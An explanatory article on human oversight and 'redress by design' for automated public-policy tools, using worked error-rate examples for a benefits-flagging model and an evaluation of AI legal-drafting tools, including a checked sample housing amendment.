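# Human review of automated policy tools and redress by design

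## What do "human in the loop" and "redress by design" mean?

An "automated policy tool" is software that public bodies use to make rules or apply them to people. When officials prepare a law, such a tool can propose wording, sort the replies to a public consultation or estimate what a rule will cost. When they apply a law, it can check a tax return, score a benefit claim or decide a permit application outright. A growing share of these tools use artificial intelligence (AI).

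"Human in the loop" and "redress by design" describe two safeguards against mistakes by automated policy tools. A human in the loop is a person who can intervene in every decision the software makes. Redress by design means building a system from the start with ways to find and correct its wrong decisions. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), an independent group that the European Commission set up in June 2018, defined both terms in a July 2020 checklist.

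### Making rules and applying them

The European Commission is looking for AI tools to "improve policy design and facilitate policy implementation", according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman asked for details of the systems that might affect people's right to good administration, including software for analysing public feedback and managing competition cases.

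Suppose a ministry is preparing a housing bill. Its lawyers give an AI drafting tool their policy instructions, and the tool returns draft clauses and a list of the existing acts the bill would have to amend. The list leaves out an older statute on tenancy deposits. Nothing on the page looks wrong, so the lawyers can catch the omission only if they already know about the statute or find it themselves. If nobody notices, parliament passes a rule that contradicts one already in force, and landlords and tenants are subject to both until parliament amends the law.

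A benefits agency runs software that scores each new claim by comparing it with past claims found to contain errors. The software flags claims with high scores, and the agency holds payment on those until a caseworker has looked at them. The software can flag a correct claim (a false positive), which makes a family wait for money the state owes it. It can also miss an incorrect claim (a false negative), in which case the agency unknowingly pays the wrong amount.

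The benefit tool produces thousands of small decisions, each about a named person, and the agency can reverse any one of them without changing the others. The drafting tool produces one text, which goes through ministers, committees and votes before it binds anyone. Somebody may catch a mistake at those stages, but a tenant has no individual decision to appeal. Concerns about rights tend to focus on individual cases. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA, 2025) names decisions about who receives public benefits and who gets asylum as areas where AI can profoundly affect people's rights.

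### Three forms of human oversight

A reviewer is the official who checks a tool's output, and overriding the output means departing from it. How much reviewers see depends on the role the organisation gives them. The High-Level Expert Group on AI distinguishes three arrangements in *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*. Human in the loop means a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human on the loop means a person can intervene during the system's design and monitor its operation. Human in command means a person can oversee the system's activity as a whole, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decide when and how to use it. That person may decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or make sure that somebody can override it.

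For the two imagined tools, the definitions might work out like this:

| | Bill-drafting tool | Benefit-flagging tool |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | A lawyer can change or reject each clause before it enters the draft | A caseworker can step in on each claim, flagged or not |
| Human on the loop | Lawyers help choose the sources the tool searches, then monitor the quality of its drafts | Officials help set the score that triggers a flag, then watch how many flags prove wrong |
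| Human in command | The ministry allows the tool for technical amendments and bars it from drafting criminal offences | The agency decides not to use the tool for disability claims, or switches it off |

An organisation can combine them and tick as many as apply on the checklist. It then has to say whether the people concerned have had specific training in oversight, whether it has a way to detect and respond to adverse effects, and whether it has a "stop button" or another procedure for safely aborting an operation.

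All three definitions describe something a person *can* do, so a caseworker who is able to open every file but opens only one in fifty still satisfies them. Fanni, Steinkogler and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing human agency through redress in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, give "human in the loop" a stronger sense, in which people are actively involved and keep full control of the decision, while the system only assists, for instance by making recommendations. They also describe a "human out of the loop", who has no means to intervene or to contest the outcome. An agency that calls its caseworkers "in the loop" may therefore mean that they control each decision or only that they are able to review it. A useful test is whether caseworkers also review unflagged claims. Leaving a claim unflagged is also a decision by the system, and if caseworkers open only the flagged files, nobody checks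 for false negatives.

ALTAI defines the three forms both beside its questions on oversight and in its glossary, but only the glossary adds that intervention in every decision is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable". The group gives no reasons, but the benefits agency shows what they might be. If 40,000 claims arrive each week and a proper check takes ten minutes, checking them all would take more than 6,600 hours a week, or about 180 caseworkers doing nothing else. Even an agency that could pay for them might not want to, since every straightforward claim would then wait in the same queue as the doubtful ones. The ministry lawyer can more easily check everything, because a bill has a limited number of clauses and a lawyer would have read each of them anyway.

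The glossary also states that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. An agency that cannot check every claim therefore owes its claimants other safeguards. FRA reached a similar view in 2025 from interviews with people who work with high-risk AI. Many providers name human oversight as their answer to the risks, but overseers may rely too heavily on the output or miss mistakes. FRA therefore wants other measures alongside oversight, and redress could be one of them.

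### Redress in the expert group's three documents

Redress means correcting a wrong decision and repairing the harm it did. *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* uses it as an umbrella term for measures that let affected people contest a decision, change its outcome or seek compensation. The AI HLEG took up redress in stages. The group had 52 members, and AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019) counted 24 from business, 17 from academia, five from civil society and six others.

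The group presented its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) on 8 April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The Guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. Smuha et al. (2021) observe in *How the EU can achieve legally trustworthy AI* that the Guidelines left the "lawful" part undeveloped. The Guidelines set out seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight, which the three forms of oversight are ways to achieve. The last is accountability, which includes adequate and accessible redress. A claimant who has lost money should have somewhere to go and get a proper answer, but the requirement in this form does not specify whether that place is a court, a complaints office or a procedure attached to the software.

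The group published its second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, on 26 June 2019. Its 33 recommendations address EU institutions and Member States, which the group regarded as buyers of AI and setters of standards as well as lawmakers. The public sector is one of the document's four main areas. ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI* highlights fifteen of the proposals that ALLAI's founders had helped to write. One is that governments should apply the Ethics Guidelines to the AI they deploy. A benefits agency that did so would take on all the guidelines' requirements, including accessible redress. Another is that people should get information about the logic and data behind algorithmic decisions. Without it, a claimant would find it hard to say what was wrong with a decision.

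ALTAI followed on 17 July 2020. It turns the seven requirements into a list of questions, which the group revised after a pilot with more than 350 stakeholders. "Redress by design" appears in the glossary and in the last question, which is whether the organisation has put redress-by-design mechanisms in place for applications that can adversely affect individuals. Many of the other questions have sub-questions, but this one has none, so an organisation can answer yes without saying which mechanisms it has, who may use them or how quickly they work.

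The benefit-flagging software clearly falls within the limit to applications that can harm *individuals*. Whether the drafting tool does is arguable, because a draft clause harms nobody, but the act that develops from it may harm many people. Elsewhere, ALTAI refers to systems that affect "humans or society", which would cover the drafting tool more easily.

### What counts as a wrong decision

According to the glossary entry, the organisation should, from the design phase, set up measures such as redundancy, alternative systems and alternative procedures so that it can detect, audit and rectify wrong decisions and, if possible, improve the system.

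The unusual part of the definition of redress by design is that it concerns wrong decisions "taken by a perfectly functioning system". A system can work as intended and still be wrong because most AI tools apply patterns from past cases to new ones, and past cases can only show what is likely to be true of the person now claiming. The glossary's definitions of quality also allow for mistakes. Accuracy is, informally, the fraction of predictions that a model gets right, and a system is reliable if it behaves as expected, even on new inputs. If the agency orders a tool that classifies 95% of claims correctly and the supplier delivers exactly that, the tool meets its contract while getting 500 out of every 10,000 claims wrong.

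A fault, by contrast, makes the output depart from the specification. If an update made the same software read monthly wages as weekly ones, for example, thousands of claimants would suddenly appear too well off to qualify. Engineers could look for the cause, correct the code and rerun the affected claims, and the tool would return the answers it should have given in the first place. This would not help the 500, because no defect caused their results and rerunning the tool on the same data would give the same answers. Somebody has to compare each of those 500 decisions with something outside the tool, such as the claimant's actual circumstances or the text of the law, and then change it.

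Software without any machine learning can go wrong in the same way. A program that applies a fixed income limit without error will refuse a claimant whose income for the year consists of one late payment of wages, even if the legislature would have wanted that person to qualify. The drafting tool is also working as designed when it misses the deposit statute, if the statute was never in the collection its designers set it to search.

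The line between a fault and a wrong result from a working system is not always clear. ALTAI describes AI bias as "systematic and repeatable errors" that create unfair outcomes, but whether such bias is a fault depends on what the agency specified. Suppose the benefit tool wrongly flags single parents twice as often as couples. If the agency made equal error rates a condition of purchase, the tool is defective and the agency can send it back. If the agency asked only for 95% accuracy overall, the tool does what was ordered, and the single parents it wrongly flags depend on redress.

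The same distinction changes what "redundancy" has to mean. The glossary explains the word under fault tolerance, the ability of a system to keep operating properly when some of its components fail. Redundancy there is extra capacity that a fault-free system would not need, such as a backup component. ALTAI asks separately, under technical robustness, whether the organisation has planned a duplicate or parallel system and whether it has tested fallback plans for errors "of whatever origin". A duplicate protects the agency well against a crashed server but is useless against a wrong decision by a working tool, because two copies of one model will give the same result for every claim, including the 500. For redress, the second route to a decision has to be able to produce a different result from the first. It could be an alternative system built on other principles, such as a plain calculation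 of entitlement from the rules, or an alternative procedure in which a caseworker decides from the file without seeing the score.

The first aim is detection, which is hard when a system functions perfectly, because no alarm goes off. Complaints will not reveal every problem either. As the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, points out, people may not know that an automated decision concerns them, so they will not challenge it. Auditing means reconstructing how the decision came about. According to ALTAI's questions on traceability, the organisation must be able to trace which data, and which model or rules, led to a given result, and it needs logs that record the results. This is also the clearest reason for the words "from the design phase", since an agency that starts keeping logs after a scandal will have no logs of the decisions that led to it.

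To rectify here means only to change the decision, so the definition is narrower than redress in the ordinary sense. If the agency restores a payment after four months, it has rectified the decision, but the claimant may have fallen behind with the rent in the meantime, and the glossary entry does not require anyone to compensate for that. Improving the system is required only "if possible", which is sensible because any change prompted by a single wrong result might make other results worse.

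Later writers adopted the phrase more readily than the idea of a system without faults. SHERPA, a research project on the ethics of AI, listed complaint and redress-by-design mechanisms among the elements it wanted in EU regulation. *Towards a Responsible AI Metrics Catalogue* (2023) describes redress by design as building in ways to detect, manage and rectify issues and errors in advance, and lists incident reporting and response as the first measure in that section. Incident reporting is useful, but it covers only problems that somebody has noticed. An organisation could do it very well and never learn about wrong decisions that looked normal to everyone involved.

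### Advice without enforcement

None of the three documents is legally binding. The European Commission appointed the group to advise on its AI strategy, and the group's mandate ended in July 2020 with ALTAI and a further paper on particular sectors, including the public sector. ALTAI expresses the opinion of the group alone. It is a self-assessment tool that organisations can use flexibly, and the group does not guarantee that a system assessed with it meets the seven requirements. However, the Commission credits those requirements with guiding the later legislation that became the AI Act.

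Access Now, an international digital rights organisation whose European policy manager, Fanny Hidvegi, was a member of the group, objected to this arrangement on the day the Recommendations came out. Hidvegi asked for "clarity on safeguards, red lines, and enforcement mechanisms" instead of more AI uptake across every sector. Access Now welcomed some of the proposals, including a ban on mass-scale scoring of citizens, but it thought the drive to spread AI quickly had displaced the precautions. It described the Guidelines as a voluntary framework.

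Access Now's complaint applies to ALTAI's redress question, although it was made a year before ALTAI. Writing after ALTAI, Fanni and colleagues found that people still had few means to contest AI decisions, which they attributed to the lack of any law requiring such means. A public body can complete the checklist and answer no to the redress question without breaking any rule, and it doesn't have to tell its claimants that the question was asked.

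## Why should a person check a tool that works as designed?

ALTAI asks organisations to prepare for wrong decisions by software that works perfectly. The number of wrong decisions a public body should expect depends partly on the quality of the software and partly on how rarely the thing it looks for occurs.

### A million claims

Suppose the benefits agency receives 1,000,000 claims a year and 1% of them are irregular, meaning that the agency would pay the wrong amount if it accepted them unchanged. The tool flags 90% of the irregular claims and 5% of the others, as the supplier promised.

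| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Correct claims | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |
| Total | 58,500 | 941,500 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that are irregular, here 9,000 out of 58,500, or 15.4%. Recall is the share of irregular claims that the tool flags, here 9,000 out of 10,000, or 90%. The supplier can truthfully advertise a tool that catches nine in ten irregular claims, while the caseworkers who open the flagged files find nothing wrong in more than five out of six. Overall accuracy doesn't show this problem. The tool classifies 94.95% of claims correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them.

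Precision is low because the base rate, the share of claims that are irregular, is only 1%. For every irregular claim there are 99 correct ones, and the tool wrongly flags 5% of those, or nearly five. If 10% of claims were irregular, about two in three of the same tool's flags would be correct, and if 2.7% were, about one in three would be.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to select housing benefit claims for review. According to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024), two out of three "high risk" cases in the pilot were receiving the wrong amount, but only one in three were after three years of real use. The campaign group blames an underperforming algorithm. The same drop could have happened with no change in the software if wrong payments were less common outside the pilot, so an agency can't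 assume that a tool will stay as precise as it was in its pilot.

DWP also scores requests for advances on Universal Credit, which claimants can ask for while they wait for their first regular payment. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, a public record of the tool, describes it as about three times more effective at identifying fraud risk than random selection. That ratio does not show how many of the flagged people did nothing wrong. In the imagined agency, 1% of claims are irregular, so if a tool were three times better than random selection, 97 of every 100 flags would be wrong.

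The agency can change these numbers without touching the model. The tool gives each claim a score, and the agency chooses the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. Some correct claims score higher than some irregular ones, so no threshold separates the two groups cleanly. The results for a lower and a higher threshold might look like this:

| Threshold | Irregular claims caught | Irregular claims missed | Correct claims flagged | Precision |
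|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,800 | 200 | 148,500 | 6.2% |
| Middle | 9,000 | 1,000 | 49,500 | 15.4% |
| High | 7,000 | 3,000 | 9,900 | 41.4% |

If the agency lowers the threshold from high to middle, it holds up about 20 correct claims for each extra irregular claim it catches. That number rises to about 124 when it goes from middle to low. A better model would reduce both kinds of error, but someone would still have to decide how many families should wait to stop one more wrong payment.

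### The errors nobody reports

People notice a false alarm because the family's money does not arrive and the caseworker who opens the file finds nothing wrong. When the tool misses an irregular claim, the payment goes out as usual. A claimant who lied will not report the error, and one who should have received more may not know about it. The missing tenancy statute in the draft housing bill is the same kind of omission, because the ministry's lawyers receive a list that looks complete.

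Looking for missed cases is also slow. At ten minutes a file, a caseworker reviewing flagged files finds an irregular claim about every 65 minutes. To find one among the unflagged files, the same caseworker would have to open about 940 files, which would take about 157 hours. A manager who counts errors found per hour will assign everyone to the flagged files, and the agency will then have a good estimate of the tool's precision but no estimate of its recall.

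*Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), DWP's own fairness assessment of the tool, shows how this can happen. It compares how often the model flagged different groups with how often an official then confirmed the flag as fraud. For some age groups, the model flagged more requests but officials confirmed a smaller share. The model also flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, though officials rejected the flagged requests of both at similar rates. DWP decided to retrain the model. However, neither measure counts fraudulent requests that the model let through. "Confirmed" also means only that an official refused to pay, so a mistaken refusal would count as a success for the model.

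Random checks can fill the gap. DWP mixes a control group in with the high-risk requests it sends to staff. The staff see no risk scores and do not know that the model produced the referrals. If the control group includes low-scoring requests, it can reveal fraud that the model missed. The National Audit Office's *DWP Report on Accounts 2025-26* (2026) explains that DWP also draws statistical samples from five or six benefits each year to estimate total fraud and error. In the imagined agency, a random sample of 10,000 unflagged claims would contain about 11 irregular ones. That result would be consistent with about 500 to 1,900 missed claims in total. The sample would show roughly how large the problem is but would not find most of the cases.

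### Four arguments for a human check

A person has to establish the facts of a sampled case before anyone can say whether the tool was right, but a sample of 10,000 covers only about 1% of the year's claims. Four further arguments support human review of the decisions themselves.

**A person can find out facts that are missing from the data.** Suppose the tool flags a claimant because £9,000 has appeared in her bank account. A caseworker calls her and learns that an insurer paid it to replace a burnt kitchen. Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns in *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024) that someone may always turn up with a relevant circumstance that the algorithm wasn't trained to handle, and he thinks an official must remain willing to consider it. Solove and Matsumi argue more broadly in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (2024) that turning a life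 into quantifiable data can strip out essential information, including people's reasons for what they did.

Their complaint applies more to a scoring model than to a language model, which can read a claimant's letter. Neither model can use a letter that the agency never asked for, but neither can a caseworker who only looks at the screen. The argument therefore supports telephoning the claimant more than it supports a second look. Before DWP had its model, it required all Universal Credit claimants to attend a face-to-face appointment, where staff verified their circumstances before paying an advance. Human review keeps some of that fact-finding, but only for people whose requests the tool flags.

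**Legal terms and discretion need judgment.** Statutes ask whether a person is "of good character" or a "danger to the community", and Sales considers AI poorly suited to such questions, at least for now. Solove and Matsumi argue that whether someone is guilty can have a correct answer, but how long the sentence should be depends on what punishment is for. An algorithm can estimate the chance that an offender will commit another crime, but the estimate does not determine how much that risk should affect the sentence.

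A benefits agency faces the same problem when it decides whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, but not when it compares an income with a fixed limit, so the argument covers only part of the agency's work. Even where judgment is needed, officials may judge badly. They also disagree about what counts as a good reason, and one may accept an excuse that another would reject. Solove and Matsumi see some value in this, because inconsistent prejudice does less harm than the same prejudice applied to everybody. That may be true across a population, but it doesn't help a claimant whose case went to the stricter official.

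**The law gives an official the power to decide, and the official may not surrender it.** In UK administrative law, the rule against improper delegation requires the person named in a statute to make the decision. The *Carltona* doctrine, from a 1943 case, allows a minister's officials to act in the minister's place, but Sales doubts that anyone can assume this extends to software. The rule against fettering discretion allows a public body to adopt a general policy as long as it remains willing to listen to someone with an unusual case.

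A statute may allow an official to waive repayment of an overpaid benefit in cases of hardship. If a tool recommends against a waiver and the official always follows the tool, the claimant has not had the decision that parliament provided for, even though an official signed the letter. Zerilli, Goñi and Masetti Placci (2024) conclude in *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness* that such uncritical reliance probably breaches both rules. Sales thinks the use of a tool could be lawful if officials can show that their oversight was meaningful, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data.

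However, these rules protect parliament's choice of decision-maker, and parliament can choose differently. They also allow some use of tools. Courts increasingly accept that applying a policy consistently is good administration, and Sales expects automation to help with consistency. Where a statute fixes the amount of a benefit and leaves no discretion, the rule against fettering discretion does not apply, but the agency still has to ask whether it may delegate the decision to software.

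**The person affected has a claim to be heard and answered.** A hearing can bring out useful facts, and Sales also values the experience of being listened to by another human being. In *Osborn v Parole Board* (2013), the UK Supreme Court drew on the idea that respecting people's dignity means treating them as capable of explaining themselves. A model that predicts what someone will do from what similar people did does not take that person's explanation into account.

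An official who reads the file and refuses the claim without contacting anybody has not heard the claimant either. The argument for a hearing is strongest for people who are about to lose something. The 940,500 people whose correct claims pass straight through do not need one before the agency pays them. Popular preference supports the argument less than it may seem to. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) describes a tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally outperform them. Better information ought to change that preference if people hold it because they overestimate officials, but an accuracy figure does not help if they want someone to listen.

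A court can hold a public authority accountable for its software without requiring an official to look at each case. Sales suggests courts could do this by tracing every automated decision to the authority that chose the system. But a claimant who wants an explanation still needs somebody who knows the case and can change the result.

### The comparison with existing officials

These arguments are easy to make about an ideal official who telephones, weighs the hardship and listens. Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai (2022) reply in *Assessing Automated Administration* that public bodies have to work with real officials, who get tired, forget things and favour evidence for what they already believe. Working in groups can make this worse, because members suppress their doubts or leave the effort to others. Coglianese and Lai cite the Challenger disaster and the Bay of Pigs, though they don't claim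 that AI would have prevented either. Their evidence on routine decisions is closer to the benefits agency's work. Outcomes of US disability claims differ markedly from one official to another, and criminal sentences vary with the defendant's race. Delay is also a failure, and Coglianese and Lai's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), in The Regulatory Review, mentions a backlog of as many as 35 million tax returns at the US Internal Revenue Service.

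Coglianese and Lai would therefore accept an imperfect tool if it does the job better than officials do now. Suppose the agency's caseworkers, reading all million claims without the tool, would catch 70% of the irregular ones and wrongly stop 8% of the rest. They would miss 3,000 irregular claims and hold up 79,200 correct ones. The tool does better on both counts, missing 1,000 irregular claims and holding up 49,500 correct ones. Its precision is 15.4%, nearly twice the caseworkers' 8.1%.

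Coglianese and Lai cite research suggesting that machine learning could reduce the jailing of people awaiting trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, and could help environmental inspectors identify up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are projections of what would happen if officials used the tools. Coglianese and Lai add that one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than the habits of a large workforce.

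They say that to automate a task, an agency needs money, expertise, a goal precise enough to state mathematically, and plenty of relevant data that match the people the tool will be used on. If it cannot meet these conditions even minimally, it should not automate. If it can, it should test whether the tool does the task better than current practice, and whether it has better effects on the people concerned and on wider society. The agency should expect to give more justification the more the tool displaces human decisions and the higher the stakes.

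Coglianese and Lai conclude that a system with no human in the loop can be lawful under American law. Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" when it delegates power, and an algorithm should fit that requirement because it cannot run without a precisely stated goal. To decide what procedure is due, courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of error and the burden on the government, so a tool that makes fewer mistakes at lower cost should do well. They suggest that due process may one day require such tools. They also point out that a chatbot may give people a better chance to be heard than hours on hold, and that eBay customers whose disputes went through its automated system were more likely to return than customers who had never had a dispute.

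There is a strong case for comparing a tool with the process it replaced. DWP's tool, for example, replaced compulsory appointments for everyone. Flagged requests that an official later approves take a median of one day longer than those approved automatically. Critics who count only the false alarms leave out the appointments that other claimants no longer have to attend. The gains need the same scrutiny. DWP told MPs in December 2025 that staff had rejected about 7,000 requests flagged by the model over three years, a direct saving of less than £5 million. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, puts those rejections at under 0.2% of applications a year and reports that the cost of the tool is unknown. DWP replies that its controls as a whole prevented far more fraud indirectly.

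Comparing people with machines also requires a common measure, and sometimes there is none. Solove and Matsumi use the name "Awful Human Argument" for the reasoning that machines make the same decisions as people with fewer mistakes. They object that machines make a different kind of decision. Coglianese and Lai concede part of this when they say that vague goals such as fairness or reasonableness must be defined mathematically before a tool can apply them. Whoever writes the definition makes one judgment for everybody, which officials used to make case by case. A poor definition therefore affects every claimant it covers. As Coglianese and Lai say, one correction can fix it for all of them, but somebody has to notice the problem first.

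### If the tool is more accurate than the official

Suppose testing shows that the tool classifies 94.95% of claims correctly, while officials get 90% right, whether the claim is correct or irregular. Zerilli and colleagues recommend leaving the results alone when a system performs substantially better than people, because human interference can make them worse.

However, even these less accurate officials would help if they reviewed only the flagged claims. They would release 44,550 of the 49,500 correct claims and wrongly release 900 of the 9,000 irregular ones. Total errors, including the 1,000 missed claims, would fall from 50,500 to 6,850. The tool is more accurate than the officials across all claims, but it is right about only 15.4% of the claims it flags, while the officials would be right about 90% of them. The calculation assumes that officials are as accurate on flagged claims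 as on others, although flagged claims may be harder, and that they do not simply follow the flag. Obtaining new facts is the best way to avoid repeating the tool's mistakes, so that argument still applies to flagged claims.

Zerilli and colleagues are right about the unflagged pile. The same officials would catch 900 of its 1,000 missed claims but would also stop 94,050 correct ones. The agency should sample that pile to learn how much the tool misses, and let an official stop a payment only on strong new evidence.

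The argument from judgment still holds where the law does not set a correct answer. The agency could test a tool on thousands of past decisions about whether claimants had a good reason for missing an appointment, but a high score would only mean that the tool usually agrees with the officials who made them. The test could never show that the tool was better than those officials. The argument fails if the tool is more accurate than officials on questions that other evidence can settle, such as whether a claimant's income is under the limit or what their date of birth is.

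The legal argument for checking does not depend on accuracy, because an official with a statutory discretion has to exercise it even if the tool would do better. Good test results may persuade parliament to give the decision to the software, but until parliament does so, they don't entitle the official to leave the decision to the tool.

As the tool improves, hearings become less useful for finding errors, because fewer of them will reveal one. People still have a claim to an explanation and to someone who can reconsider the decision, although the legal scholar Aziz Huq has questioned whether individual appeals are a good way to provide this. A claimant whom the agency has correctly refused still has to manage without the money, and can reasonably expect somebody to explain the refusal.

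## What must a person check when AI helps draft or revise a law?

When AI helps a ministry draft or revise a housing bill, the ministry's lawyers have to find the mistakes in that one text, preferably before parliament passes it. A benefits agency can check a random sample of files to estimate how often its tool is wrong, but the lawyers can't do this with a single bill.

### Core, quasi-core and ancillary uses

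How much lawyers need to check depends on what the tool did. *Risks Without Rights?* (Rangone and Megale, 2025) groups the uses of AI in law-making by how close they come to the decision. Core uses are part of the decision. They include writing a law or an amendment, searching existing rules for ones to repeal, and sorting consultation responses. Quasi-core uses, such as estimating a law's effects, fall between deciding and helping someone decide. Ancillary uses help the institution run without affecting the content of its rules.

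| Category | Example | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Core | A councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, used ChatGPT to write an ordinance | Oversight by people from different fields, explanations of how the tool works, disclosure of its sources, public data |
| Quasi-core | Italy and Brazil use AI to group similarly worded amendments | Disclosure and public data |
| Ancillary | Estonia's parliament uses speech recognition to produce its verbatim records | General public information, such as a register of AI tools |

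Rangone and Megale want people to make the final decision in core uses. If a tool finds two overlapping rules, for example, an official should decide whether to repeal the older one. They do not think this is enough, because the official may trust the tool too much or never retrace how it reached its result. They therefore want lawyers and computer scientists to work on the tool together, and prefer open-source software that other public bodies can reuse.

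The categories are useful, but the same tool can move between them. Two amendments might differ only in one word, with "may" in one and "must" in the other. If software groups them together and a committee discusses only the first, the software has in effect removed the second from the debate. Rangone and Megale recognise this danger, so they don't treat grouping as merely clerical.

Some uses of AI described as ancillary deserve the same caution as drafting. France's LLaMandement project uses a language model to produce memoranda for meetings between ministries, and a minister who reads only the memorandum will not learn about an exception it leaves out. The EU institutions use machine translation, and all official language versions of an EU regulation are equally authentic, so a translation error that reaches the published text is an error in the law. A ministry would do better to classify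 each use by what would happen if the output were wrong and nobody noticed.

Rangone and Megale think the EU's AI Act wholly or partly overlooks core and quasi-core uses, so they look to voluntary codes of conduct. They suggest that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments, could provide such a code for law-making. The Union has published guidelines for using AI in parliaments, but it can't make parliaments follow them.

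### How the LEOS tools work

LEOS is an open-source web editor that the European Commission developed for drafting legislation. It works with structured text, so it can record a reference such as "Article 4 of Regulation (EU) 2016/679" as a link to the provision, along with the dates on which the provision entered into force and ceased to apply. A word processor stores the same reference as a string of characters.

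Researchers at the University of Bologna have built AI additions to LEOS for the Commission. Palmirani and Vitali's *Final Report on Proof of Concept* describes tools that suggest references and definitions from existing law. The tools generate no new text, because the researchers wanted to avoid invented statements that could affect democratic law-making. Suggestions appear in a panel beside the draft, and the drafter confirms them, discards them or drags them into the text.

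Palmirani, Corazza and colleagues (2025) then carried out a further Commission-funded study with four tools, reported in *Hybrid AI to Enhance Legal Drafting with LEOS*. One of them, REFERA, completes references. A drafter types a partial reference, such as "Regulation 406", and adds subject terms from EuroVoc, the EU's thesaurus. The tool looks for acts with the same number and year. If it finds none, it accepts any act that contains the numbers, and it also allows for one mistyped character each in the number and the year.

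REFERA then ranks the candidates by subject. It turns each subject term into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of its words. It averages the vectors of the drafter's terms into one vector, *q*, and the vectors of each candidate act's terms into another, *d*. The score is their cosine similarity, *q·d* / (|*q*||*d*|), which is highest when the vectors point in the same direction. The system leaves out repealed law, and a drafter can set a date to see the version that applied then.

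DEFINA searches for definitions that share words with the drafter's term and also compares their subjects. If a definition only refers to another act, DEFINA follows the reference one step and includes the text it finds there. RECONTA predicts which recitals, the numbered reasons at the start of an EU act, belong to which article. TREND offers templates for clauses that require an institution to report on something.

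### How well they performed

Palmirani and colleagues tested REFERA on incomplete references to EU energy acts. They tested DEFINA on finding existing definitions that might help with terms EU law had not yet defined, and junior legal researchers judged whether its suggestions were helpful. For RECONTA, Palmirani's team trained a language model on pairs of articles and recitals from digital legislation and tested it on two cybersecurity acts.

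| Tool | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REFERA, one subject term | Correct act ranked first / in top five / in top ten | 20% / 40% / 80% |
| REFERA, two or three terms | Correct act ranked first / in top five / in top ten | 30% / 70% / 100% |
| DEFINA | Helpful definition in top five | 62%, or 72% when it returned anything |
| RECONTA | Precision / recall for related pairs | 51% / 45% |

A drafter who always accepted REFERA's first suggestion would insert the wrong act at least 70% of the time. The tool is more useful to someone who opens the top ten suggestions and chooses among them. That result is uncertain, though, because the researchers tested only "several" documents. Every REFERA score is a multiple of 10%, which is consistent with a test of ten references. If so, a score of 70% would be compatible with a true rate between about 35% and 93%.

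DEFINA's two scores imply that it returned nothing for about one term in seven. An empty result at least prompts the drafter to look elsewhere. About half the links that RECONTA suggested were wrong, and it missed more than half of the real ones. Its 99% score on unrelated pairs is as uninformative as the benefits agency's overall accuracy, because nearly all pairs are unrelated.

The collection behind REFERA and DEFINA holds about 15,000 regulations and directives from 2010 to 2021. Unless someone updates it, the tools cannot suggest an act from 2024, and an act that the EU repealed in 2023 will still appear to be in force. Current language models may well do better than these tools, which rely partly on older search methods. But language models can also make up convincing references, which a tool that only retrieves stored acts cannot do.

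Both tools also respond only when prompted. REFERA can complete a reference that the drafter has started to type, but it does not alert the drafter to an older statute on tenancy deposits. The ministry's lawyers could use it while drafting the entire housing bill and still leave that statute out.

### Checking a short amendment

Suppose the ministry wants landlords to return deposits within 14 days instead of 30. Section 12 of the imaginary Housing Act currently provides:

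> (1) A landlord must return a tenant's deposit within 30 days after the tenancy ends.
>
> (2) Subsection (1) does not apply to any amount in dispute before a tribunal.

The AI tool proposes this amendment:

> For section 12 substitute: "A landlord should return a tenant's deposit within 14 days after the tenancy ends. 'Tenant' means a tenant under section 3 of the Rent Act 1988."
>
> Omit section 19.

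The new deadline is correct and the text is easy to read. It also contains or causes seven mistakes.

The lawyer first checks the reference by opening the Rent Act in the official database, choosing the version that will apply when the amendment takes effect. If the Act did not exist, the search would fail at once. The Act does exist, but parliament moved the definition of "tenant" to section 5 in 2016, and section 3 now deals with rent books. Software that checks only whether a link works would accept the reference, but the lawyer finds the error by reading the provision.

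The lawyer then finds a conflict in section 5 by searching the Housing Act for every use of "tenant" and comparing its definition with the Rent Act's. The Housing Act's definition includes lodgers, but the Rent Act's excludes them. Under the amendment, a lodger would be a tenant when paying a deposit but not when asking for it back.

A word-by-word comparison of the old and new section 12 shows that "must" has become "should". The tool may have made this change for style, but a landlord who keeps the money could now argue that the deadline is only advice. The lawyer has to check whether each changed word gives anyone a right or takes one away.

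The comparison also shows that subsection (2) is missing. Without that exception, a landlord can no longer delay paying a tenant €400 while they dispute the cost of a broken window before a tribunal. Exceptions in other parts of the Act are harder to trace, so the lawyer should list every exception to the old rule and find where each appears in the new law. Rangone and Megale describe a similar weakness in software that counts legal obligations but ignores the provisions that limit them or exempt people from them.

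Comparing the two versions of section 12 does not reveal the remaining mistakes, one of which concerns timing. If a tenancy ended 20 days before the amendment takes effect, the landlord has 11 days left to pay on the day before it takes effect, but is six days late the next day. The lawyer can find this mistake by working through cases on both sides of the starting date. The amendment needs a transitional provision that states which tenancies it covers.

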